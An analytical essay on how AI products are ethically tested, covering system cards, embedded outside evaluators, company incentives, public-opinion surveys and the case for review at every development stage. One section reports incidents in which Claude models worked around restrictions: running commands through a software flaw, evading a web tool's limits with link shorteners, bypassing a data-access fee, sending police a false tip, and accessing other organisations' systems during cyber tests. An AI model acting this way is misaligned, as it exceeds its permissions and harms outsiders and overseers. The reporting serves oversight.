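Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, included ethical tests for political bias, discrimination and flattery, and safety tests, such as whether the models would help someone make biological weapons or obey instructions an attacker had hidden in a web page. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, covered flattery, bias and deception as well as factual errors and dangerous capabilities. It gave no results on emotional dependence, but OpenAI published some that October in an addendum on sensitive conversations and said it would make such tests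 standard for future models.

Google published less. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about three weeks after the public could first use the model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google reported automated safety results only as changes from the previous version, so readers could see that the model had become worse at following some content rules but not how often it broke them.

More recent election testing has included both ethical and safety tests. According to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% for political neutrality in April 2026 and Opus 4.7 scored 95%. Neutrality is an ethical matter because it concerns whether a product treats people with different politics fairly. To test for misuse, Anthropic also simulated influence campaigns in which an attacker gradually steers the model towards producing propaganda. Opus 4.7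 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts in another election-related test, though its true failure rate on prompts of the same kind could still be about half a percent.

The 2025 cards left out much that matters to users. They mostly described tests of models rather than whole products, so they had little on subscription terms, push notifications or the persona that another company might add. Few of their tests followed users over weeks. They gave scores for bias and flattery but didn't state what score would have held back the release. Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar thresholds for dangerous capabilities, at which a model needed stronger safeguards. For the ethical tests, the cards reported results but not whether those results had affected the decision to release the model.

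### Outside evaluators

A developer chooses what goes into its system card, and outsiders can check that choice only if the developer gives them access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo objects that companies may use a model internally long before then, and that many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and as an evaluator it would benefit from that change. Its point about procedures still applies to ethical testing, because a test of the model alone can't show how a company handles user complaints.

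In October 2026, Anthropic announced access close to that of an employee for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

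METR had already shown that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim.

Readers can't always check such judgements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just information in the narrow categories. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster.

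OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce's assignment comes closest to ethical testing. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This checks the tests' construct validity, and it covers private tests that reviews of published benchmarks can't examine.

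The critics' main complaint is about access. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx also objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it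 falls short of Altman's pledge.

Both programmes depend on the company's consent, and a developer that admits one evaluator can turn away another. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Most of the outside work also concerns misuse, loss of human control and the pace of AI research, so an assessor could do it well without learning whether ChatGPT makes lonely users dependent.

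### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many companies that sell AI products never train a model. Among the experienced respondents in Baldwin and colleagues' study, about half used Google's cloud AI services and 43% used models through a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers infer that development teams mostly rely on models others have trained. There is much less evidence on how these companies test, because the system cards and embedded evaluators described above concern the model developers. Most of it comes from surveys and from tests that outsiders run on products already on sale.

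A company that buys access to a model can't inspect it closely. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that he couldn't find out which biases had gone into tuning a model or what values its maker had applied in adding safeguards. The model's developer, in turn, doesn't know every product that customers will build. It might find no bias when the model answers general questions, but a software company could then instruct the same model to look for "culture fit" in job applications, using past managers' ratings as a guide. Unless the software company tests this hiring tool, neither company will have tested it, though each could point to the other's safeguards.

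Ethical testing is also harder for small companies and for those that build products for clients. One manager in Baldwin and colleagues' survey worked at a company with fewer than five people. Another built what clients asked for and wrote that "we cannot control the end usage". Such a developer could still test the product for the use the client described, but the client would have to pay for the time.

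Tests of finished products suggest that this gap matters. Companion apps did far worse than general chatbots in Liao and colleagues' simulated crisis conversations. The conversations can't show whether the makers of those apps skipped such tests, ran poor ones, or saw the results and released the products anyway.

### Why companies run some tests and not others

Ethical testing can delay a launch. In the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, product teams typically worked towards goals between two weeks and three months away, while ethics teams wanted to plan much further ahead. A four-week trial of emotional dependence could take up most of a quarter, including recruitment and analysis. One interviewee told Smith and colleagues that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". A product manager who delays a launch therefore gives up a likely reward to prevent a harm that may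 never occur or may never be traced to the product.

Teams in a hurry also tend to choose quick repairs. One company blocked a list of terms before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. An ethics worker at another company tried to recommend only fixes that a team could apply at the very end of development, because most teams began to think about ethics only then. By that stage, it was rarely realistic to collect better data, which might have dealt with the cause.

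When responsibility is unclear, companies can more easily skip a test without anyone deciding to. Baldwin and colleagues asked managers who was responsible for following ethics principles and let them choose more than one answer. The development team and upper management were each named by 64%, and an ethics committee and the legal and compliance team by 43% each. Sharing the work becomes a problem when each group assumes that another has done it. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that he trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool. Earlier research had found that engineers and designers saw product managers as the gatekeepers, but the managers in this study saw themselves as upholding standards set by people above them.

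The resources a practice requires also affect whether companies do it, mainly when it would delay a launch. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, people whose employers offered clear incentives were more likely to report audits, bias testing and adversarial testing. Incentives had no statistically significant link to protecting privacy or to transparency work, some of which one person can do without approval. Training is a partial exception to the preference for low-resource practices. The researchers class it as high-resource because employers usually have to provide it, yet it was the second most common practice, perhaps because a course doesn't delay a product.

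The strongest association in the survey was between having a formal policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. The odds of such testing were 14.44 times as high where a policy existed, after the researchers allowed for company size, industry and the other workplace conditions. This does not make testing 14 times as likely. If 5% of people without a policy did it, the corresponding figures would be

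$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 14.44\approx 0.76, \qquad \frac{0.76}{1+0.76}\approx 0.43,$$

so the share would rise from 5% to 43%. That would still be a large difference, but it doesn't show that writing a policy causes testing. Companies that already attack their own products may be the ones that bother to write a policy.

Legal risk was the most effective argument that ethics staff had. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that a single lawyer citing a regulation could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Another participant saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today" when a fairness fix would hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk. Public scandals also gave ethics teams more power for a while, and some projects that began in a crisis continued after it ended.

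These pressures lead companies to run some tests but narrow what they test for. One participant's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company moved it to legal compliance. Others struggled to justify work that would help only a small group, because it barely changed the figures managers used to judge a product. A company with these incentives is least likely to run a test that is slow, concerns few users and isn't required by law. A test of whether a companion chatbot makes its most isolated adult users dependent on it could easily fit all three descriptions.

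## What surveys show about the belief that products go untested

A mother who wonders whether anyone tested her daughter's companion chatbot before release has much less information than the people who built it. She may still have a firm opinion, and opinions like hers affect which products people trust and which laws politicians propose.

There is no traceable source in English or Chinese for the claim that most respondents in a survey said companies don't ethically test AI products before release. The claim comes without a sponsor, date, sample or question wording. Such a survey may exist, but the claim can't count as a finding until someone can read the questionnaire.

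How the survey recruited people would also matter. CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster, reported a poll in which 95.9% of respondents wanted clear labels on media products made with generative AI. The poll ran in five languages, and 7,438 internet users chose to vote within 24 hours. People who vote in such a poll probably care more about AI than those who skip it, so the figure doesn't describe any country's population. An open poll about testing would have the same weakness.

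### The closest question

The nearest traceable evidence is an online survey of 3,000 American adults, reported in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ethics in the Age of AI*. The centre, at Santa Clara University in California, commissioned the survey through the firm Pollfish on 7 November 2023. One question read: "Do you think the companies developing AI are considering ethics while designing the technology?" Of the respondents, 45% answered yes and 55% no. The stated margin of error was two percentage points.

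Considering ethics is different from testing for it. A company could hold a workshop on fairness before building a hiring tool and never check how the tool treats applicants. Someone who answered yes might still believe that AI products go untested, so a question about testing could have produced a larger majority. It could also have produced a smaller one, because someone who thinks companies care only about money may assume they run tests to avoid lawsuits. The question also covered all AI companies together, so the answers can't show whether people think differently about OpenAI and the maker of a little-known companion app.

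When asked whether AI would help or harm society overall, 55% of respondents chose help. At least 10% of the sample must therefore have expected AI to help society while thinking that its makers were not considering ethics.

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics offers three explanations for the 55%: people may not know what companies do about ethics, may think that few companies do it, or may think that it doesn't work. Only the first two would naturally lead someone to believe that products go untested. Someone with the third view might accept that a company tested its product but think the test was useless.

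The survey is also three years old, and 45% of respondents had never used a tool such as ChatGPT, so many knew the industry's products only from the news.

### What newer polls measure

Pollsters have since asked more about what people fear and what they want governments to do. In a CNN and SSRS poll of 1,206 American adults on 16 and 17 September 2026, 71% said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 85% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans (김, 2026, *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, in Korean). In another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

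The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a similar result in October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the public has little confidence in either party to manage the technology. Labow (2026) writes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

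A respondent could give any of these answers without believing that products go untested. They might think that companies test for the wrong things, or that companies shouldn't evaluate their own products. They might also worry about job losses, which even a fair and honest chatbot could cause.

Some earlier surveys asked about testing, but only whether people wanted it. The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, found widespread support for safety testing in nine countries. Fairclough's *Voters Want Rigorous Safety Checks on AI Tools* reports similar support among American voters, from a poll by Data for Progress and the campaign group Design It for Us. People can want products tested and still believe that they already are, as most presumably do with car brakes.

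The closest Chinese survey also doesn't show whether people think companies already test their products. 许 and 王 (2026), in *广州八成市民使用过AI 最期待AI率先应用于民生*, describe household interviews with 5,000 Guangzhou residents, which the city's statistics bureau published in September 2026. About half of the residents felt positive about AI's future, and only 7.3% felt negative. When asked what would help AI develop well, they most often chose clearer laws, stronger privacy protection and closer government supervision. Residents were much more positive than respondents in the American polls, though the questions differed and people may speak more cautiously to an official interviewer.

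EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) is somewhat more relevant, because it concerns how companies behave. The accounting and consulting firm found that senior executives were on average half as worried as consumers about whether companies follow principles of responsible AI. Consumers may worry too much, but EY also found that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models, which suggests that some executives worry too little. EY sells advice on such controls, so it has an interest in finding that companies lack them.

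### How wording can produce a majority

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether companies ethically test AI products before release, and 450 answer "not tested", 150 "tested" and 400 "don't know". A journalist could report this result in several ways without getting any number wrong.

| What the journalist counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Not tested", among everyone | 450 ÷ 1,000 | 45% |
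| "Not tested", among people with an opinion | 450 ÷ 600 | 75% |
| "Tested", among everyone | 150 ÷ 1,000 | 15% |
| Everyone who did not answer "not tested" | 550 ÷ 1,000 | 55% |

The headline "Three in four believe AI products go untested" would be wrong without the words "of those with an opinion". The 75% figure excludes the two-fifths of the sample who said they didn't know, which is also an informative answer.

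The pollster could also remove the "don't know" option. If a share $g$ of the undecided people then chose "not tested", the new result would be

$$0.45 + 0.40g,$$

which could be anything from 45% to 85%. It would be a majority as soon as more than one in eight of the undecided people chose that answer. Nobody would have learned anything new about AI companies in the meantime.

The Santa Clara question had no "don't know" option, so its 55% probably includes some guesses. A question in the same survey about access to election information included the option "I'm not sure", and 24% chose it. If 24% had also been unsure about companies' ethics, and had split evenly when forced to choose, 43% of respondents would have had a real opinion against the companies and 33% a real opinion for them. On another question, only 7% said they had no opinion. With that share unsure, those against the companies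 would still have been a majority, at 51.5%. Under an even split, the majority disappears once 10% of respondents are unsure.

ZDNET's *Do companies have ethical guidelines for AI use?* reports a Deloitte survey in which 56% of professionals were unsure whether companies had such guidelines. Many people are probably also unsure whether a particular product was tested, since that should be harder to find out.

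The answer options also affect the newer polls. In the CNN poll, 88% were worried about AI surpassing human intelligence and 12% looked forward to it. Those figures add up to 100%, so the results have no separate category for people who felt neither or both. In the same poll, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on their personal finances and 18% expected a positive one, so about a third expected neither.

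Grouping the answers differently can also change the apparent result. *Никакой морали* (Латун, 2026) reports on a survey by Russia's state-owned pollster VCIOM. Its headline figure is that a third of Russians don't believe AI can make ethical decisions, while only 6% think it can. A VCIOM expert told the newspaper that eight in ten don't believe it can. The "third" and the "eight in ten" probably come from grouping the same answers differently. Respondents were judging what AI can do, not how carefully companies check it, and a hiring tool can pass a fairness test without being able to make moral judgements.

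Even small changes in the answer options may matter. In the Santa Clara survey, 70% agreed that AI companies should stop temporarily to allow time to consider the effects on society. This seems to conflict with the CBS News poll, in which respondents preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Opinion may have changed in three years, but a short pause is also easier to support than an end to development.

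Some pollsters explain a subject before asking about it, in case respondents know little about it. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 3,610 registered American voters read a briefing before giving their views on regulation. It described the benefits of AI and the concern that AI programs might cause unintended harm or be misused. This is a sensible way to learn what people would think of a policy if they knew more about it, but it is less suitable for measuring whether they already believe that products go untested, since the briefing could change that belief. Respondents would probably answer differently after reading a developer's test results than after reading about a suicide linked to a chatbot.

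A better question would name one product and one kind of test, such as whether the maker of a hiring tool checked that it treats men and women equally. Respondents could choose "yes, thoroughly", "yes, but not well enough", "no" or "don't know". These options would separate people who think there was no test from those who think the test was inadequate. The pollster could then ask respondents why they chose their answer.

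### Why people might believe it

The Santa Clara survey didn't ask people for their reasons. Several well-documented circumstances could produce the belief, but their influence on it is still conjecture.

Companies may run tests that the public doesn't see. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, nine of which had results by launch day. They found no safety disclosure for 813 models, although the companies could have tested those privately. This lack of disclosure can hardly explain what Americans thought in 2023, because the tools named in the survey were all American.

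Published tests may also concern other risks. The largest American developers publish system cards, but their 2025 cards contained little about how products affect users over time. The public may have noticed this, but that is conjecture, and few people outside the field are likely to read a system card. More plausibly, someone who hears in the news that companies test whether a model could help build a weapon may infer that they don't test whether it flatters teenagers.

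Known incidents could have a stronger effect because people remember them. A parent who read about Adam Raine's suicide after exchanges with ChatGPT could easily conclude that nobody had tested the product. No survey result shows how many people reasoned this way, and the Santa Clara respondents could not have had this case in mind because they were surveyed before Raine died in 2025. The inference is also unreliable, since ethics workers have described employers that knew about a problem before launch and released the product anyway.

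Commercial pressure is the only one of these reasons that survey respondents themselves gave, but they were experts answering a different question. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 602 technology leaders, researchers and others whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good" by 2030. *Experts Question the Future of Ethical AI* (Leise) reports that 68% said no. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) reports that many worried organisations would use AI mainly for profit and social control, and doubted that people could agree on what is ethical. The respondents were not a random sample, because Pew invited people it had chosen and encouraged them to share the link. The survey recorded what some well-informed people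 expected in 2021, and it can't be used to infer what the public believes now.

There is newer evidence that the pressure is real. EY (2026) surveyed senior executives and concluded that companies were adopting autonomous AI faster than they were developing controls for it. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% of the 202 respondents, who worked at American public companies worth more than $1 billion, said their company had a formal policy on AI governance. Yet 47% said someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. These were mostly companies using AI agents in their work, which is different from selling a chatbot to the public, and bypassing governance does not necessarily mean skipping an ethical test. Ordinary people may think untested products are common because they suspect this kind of haste, but that remains conjecture.

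General distrust of companies may explain the belief that AI products go untested better than any fact about AI does. Tech.co reports an older survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which 79% of Americans trusted businesses "not much" or "not at all" to adopt AI responsibly. In the Santa Clara survey, 51% didn't trust the companies creating AI, close to the 55% who thought those companies weren't considering ethics. Perhaps many people answered the ethics question based on whether they trusted the companies. The overall percentages aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't show whether the same people gave both answers. Even if the same people did, their belief that companies ignore ethics could have caused their distrust.

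### What the belief is evidence of

If a good survey did find that most people think AI products go untested, it would be evidence about testing only to the extent that people would have answered differently had the tests taken place. Write $B$ for the finding that a majority holds this belief. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{no tests}\mid B)}{P(\text{tests}\mid B)} = \frac{P(B\mid \text{no tests})}{P(B\mid \text{tests})}\times\frac{P(\text{no tests})}{P(\text{tests})}.$$

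The first fraction on the right measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose the chance of such a majority is 70% if companies run no tests and 65% if they run tests in private. The fraction is then about 1.08, and someone who was 50% confident that there were no tests should become only about 52% confident. If the public can't see the tests, the fraction is 1 and the survey result should not change anyone's confidence.

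Users can't tell from a product's behavior whether its maker skipped a test or ran it and ignored the result. Still, a user whose companion chatbot continues an intimate scene after she has refused knows something relevant about how the product behaves, and thousands of such users might know a good deal between them.

The belief that products go untested is better evidence of distrust or poor disclosure than of a lack of testing, and an experiment could help tell distrust and poor disclosure apart. Researchers could show half of the respondents a company's published test results, show the others nothing, and ask everyone whether the company had tested its product. If the group that saw the results was much less likely to say no, poor disclosure would be part of the explanation, and publishing results might help. If both groups answered alike, people may have distrusted the company too much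 to believe its results, or found the results too hard to understand. Neither outcome would establish whether the tests took place, which would require examining the test records.

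## The argument for review at every stage, and the objections

The case for full-process review, in which named people decide at each stage whether work may continue, rests on four premises:

1. Ethical harms arise at every stage, including research and development.
2. A test before launch can't settle what will happen in use.
3. Early reviewers can change more but know less, while late reviewers know more but can change less.
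4. Developers won't do enough about these problems unless somebody makes them.

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because better testing and monitoring in use might deal with the same problems without giving anyone the power to stop the work. It therefore matters whether each premise is true and whether it supports review in particular.

### Harm during research and development

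Some early decisions cause harm that appears only later. If a research lead sets out to learn which displays of affection keep teenagers online longest, engineers can follow the plan correctly and still produce a chatbot that exploits loneliness. A hiring tool trained on prejudiced managers' ratings can pass a fairness test that relies on the same ratings. 杨 and colleagues therefore recommend different checks at different stages, such as examining a model's objective during training and comparing its performance across groups during evaluation.

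Other early decisions wrong people immediately. A laboratory that trains a model on private conversations without permission wrongs the people who wrote them, even if it later abandons the product.

Testing can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

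In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

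Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached them. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic says that most of the incidents involved a model working around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task, and that they had minimal effect on the world. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders can't estimate how common the incidents are.

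Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. The company discovered the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

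In a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, a practice it has since dropped. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

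These incidents show that development can harm outsiders, at least when a model can act on the internet. They support the case for ethics review less strongly. A reviewer could have questioned the institute's decision to leave the internet on, and might have noticed that Haiku's instructions allowed it to submit forms. But a reviewer of the four cybersecurity tests would have read that the models had no internet access and approved the plan. A technical check of the connection and monitoring that raised an alarm within hours would have been more useful. Anthropic responded along these lines, switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

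### What a clean test leaves open

Even a large test with no failures leaves room for many failures in use. Suppose a companion chatbot fails in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and a tester runs $n$ independent conversations. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open is the one at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

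$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a chatbot that completes 3,000 test conversations without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, that means up to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To rule out more than about one failure a day, the company would need three million clean test conversations.

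The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent. If the tester ran 300 scripts ten times each, and every script gave the same result each time, the test contained only 300 independent trials, so the limit rises to 1%, or 10,000 failures a day.

An average failure rate can also hide a danger to a small group. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is with a recently bereaved user. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 such conversations. Even if all 30 were clean, the failure rate for that group could still be almost 10%, so nearly all of the possible 1,000 daily failures could happen to bereaved users. Testers can add conversations for groups they know to be at risk, but not for groups nobody has thought of.

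The results apply only to the version and uses the company tested. An update may change how the chatbot responds to grief, and a teenager may start confiding in a chatbot meant for homework help. 杨 and colleagues object that sorting systems by risk in advance assumes people can foresee the risks, although many depend on the setting or emerge only in use. Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so even a very large test may not show how they treat real users.

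Short tests also miss slow effects such as dependence, as the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues showed. 杨 and colleagues describe the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself about two months later. They argue that such a risk develops through continuing interaction, not in a single event. Gavalas's father sued Google, but a lawsuit doesn't establish what part the chatbot played, and one case can't show how often this happens.

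The second premise is therefore sound for products that pass their tests. A failed test can be much more decisive than a passed one. If the companion mishandles 300 of 3,000 crisis conversations, the company can postpone the launch without waiting for evidence from real users.

Monitoring is the most direct way to collect the evidence missing from a test that found no failures. If the failure rate is 0.1%, a company that checks 3,000 random conversations a day will find about three failures, provided its checkers recognise them. However, reading users' intimate conversations raises a privacy problem, and the company must still decide what to do about the failures it finds.

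### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the harm while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his explanation that early in a technology's development "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

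*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life.

For example, engineers can easily remove a companion chatbot's memory feature during design, but they may not yet know whether it will make users dependent. Two years later the company may have good evidence of dependence. By then it has advertised a companion that remembers, other features rely on the memory, and removing it could distress the users the company wants to protect.

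Invented numbers can show what extra reviews might add. Suppose all the product's potential harms are equally serious, and reviewers act on every harm they recognise and never forget one.

| Time of review | Harms recognisable by then | Share of a newly recognised harm that reviewers can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 20% | 90% |
| Just before launch | 50% | 60% |
| Operation | 90% | 20% |

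In this example, a single review would prevent $0.2\times0.9=18\%$ of the total harm if done during research, 30% if done just before launch, and 18% if done in operation. So if a company can afford only one review, the conventional choice of reviewing just before launch is best.

Reviewing before launch and again in operation would prevent

$$0.5\times0.6+0.4\times0.2=38\%.$$

Adding the research review would raise this to

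$$0.2\times0.9+0.3\times0.6+0.4\times0.2=44\%.$$

The research review adds six percentage points. That could be well worth the effort for an AI companion sold to teenagers, but not for a tool that sorts holiday photos.

The benefit depends on how much reviewers can know early. Genus and Stirling note that experience with similar technologies can help people avoid big mistakes before they have operational knowledge of a new one. For example, a company developing the tenth companion chatbot can learn from the first nine. If its reviewers could recognise half the harms during research, instead of a fifth, the three reviews together would prevent 53% of the harm, with 15 percentage points of that coming from the research review.

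AI products may also be easier to change once they are in use than power stations are, because a company can sometimes restore an earlier model within hours. But it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and it will find it hard to give up a feature that brings in most of its revenue. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore best read as a tendency that is stronger for some decisions than for others.

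Genus and Stirling list remedies that Collingridge proposed beyond predicting harm earlier, including keeping options open, making a technology easier to control and making it less sensitive to error. An early reviewer who can't tell whether a chatbot's memory feature will cause dependence can still require engineers to build it so that the company can switch it off separately. This is more realistic than forecasting how a million people will feel about the chatbot.

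Even early review can come too late to affect the main decisions. Genus and Stirling discuss the criticism that efforts to involve the public in decisions about technology have remained marginal because other people made the important commitments elsewhere, often earlier. A committee could spend weeks reviewing the research plan for an AI companion after executives had already promised investors a product for teenagers.

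### Whether developers need a push

Companies have reasons to skip slow or inconvenient tests, including short deadlines and rewards for launching products. Yang and Du (2025), in *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, add that a developer knows far more about its product than customers or regulators do, and that outsiders find it expensive to check its claims. If the company also doubts that real precautions will work, it has more reason to choose measures that only look responsible. Yang and Du cite former members of an ethics team that Microsoft cut, who told reporters that competitive pressure had made the company's leaders impatient with long-term ethical questions.

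The incidents at Anthropic are evidence on both sides. The company searched its own records, published embarrassing findings and gave up a useful way of testing, which is evidence against the view that developers do nothing unprompted. But the Philadelphia police didn't know that an AI model had written the tip until Anthropic told them, and they might never have found out if the company had kept quiet.

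The fourth premise is therefore too broad if it means that no developer will do enough. A more defensible version is that outsiders can't rely on every developer to do enough, or easily tell which ones have done so. This supports an outside requirement, but not necessarily review. California's Adam's Law, for example, leaves the decision to launch with the company. China's 2026 measures require ethics review for some AI work.

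### Cost, paperwork and competence

Repeated review takes up a larger share of working time in a small company than in a large one. Suppose a company ships an update every week, and three people each spend half a day reviewing it. That adds up to 78 working days a year. If each employee works 220 days a year, this is about 7% of all working time in a company of five people, and less than 0.1% in a company of 500. Users may also have to wait longer for a useful product or an urgent safety fix.

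Companies can spend less time on review by reviewing only changes that might significantly affect people. If six of the 52 updates need review, the small company spends nine working days on it, or less than 1% of its time. Someone still has to sort the updates, and a change that looks minor may turn out to be important. Companies could release urgent safety fixes immediately and review them afterwards.

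Reviewers can also avoid repeating one another's work. 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, interviewed medical ethics specialists for the newspaper China Science Daily. One of them, Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University, suggests that after one hospital has fully reviewed a study, two committee members at each of the others could do a simplified check. Liu still wants each hospital to do some review of risky procedures, because a plan that is safe at a leading hospital may not be safe at one with less experience. Similarly, a small software company could use the model developer's test results but would still need to examine its own product.

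Reducing the cost does not prevent empty paperwork. Ethics washing means displaying ethical procedures that don't change what a company builds or sells. Yang and Du define it more narrowly, as combining a hypocritical motive with a false result. A company takes a step that doesn't solve an ethical problem, then misleadingly describes it as a solution. They note that many technology companies have set up AI ethics committees, but that little is known about how they work or what they achieve. Many people fear that some now exist only for show.

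Ethics washing can leave users worse off than having no procedure. Yang and Du give the example of someone who believes a company's privacy promise and uploads information they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The harm does not require hypocrisy, since a sincere committee that lacks the power to change a companion chatbot may also falsely reassure parents.

Extra review points add nothing if reviewers can't reject a project, so supporters of review have to show that it changes decisions. Suppose a committee approves 200 projects in two years without changing any of them. The committee may be useless, or teams may be fixing problems before they apply. It would help outsiders tell which if the committee published its reasons and a comparison of each plan before and after review.

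Yang and Du don't call for abandoning ethics review. They expect that as it matures, it could greatly narrow the gap between what developers know and what regulators know. They also want developers to disclose how they design and test products, within the limits of trade secrecy, and suggest involving third parties in enforcement. Their criticism gives good reason to reject review that has no authority or keeps no records, but less reason to reject all review.

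Reviewers may have authority but lack the knowledge to use it well. In 张's interviews, Liu says that ethics committees at Chinese institutions vary widely in ability. Committees need members who understand the technology under review, such as brain-computer interfaces, or at least an independent adviser who does. An AI product could require even more kinds of expertise over its life. A privacy specialist may be the right person to question a plan for collecting conversations but have little idea whether a trial of emotional dependence is long enough.

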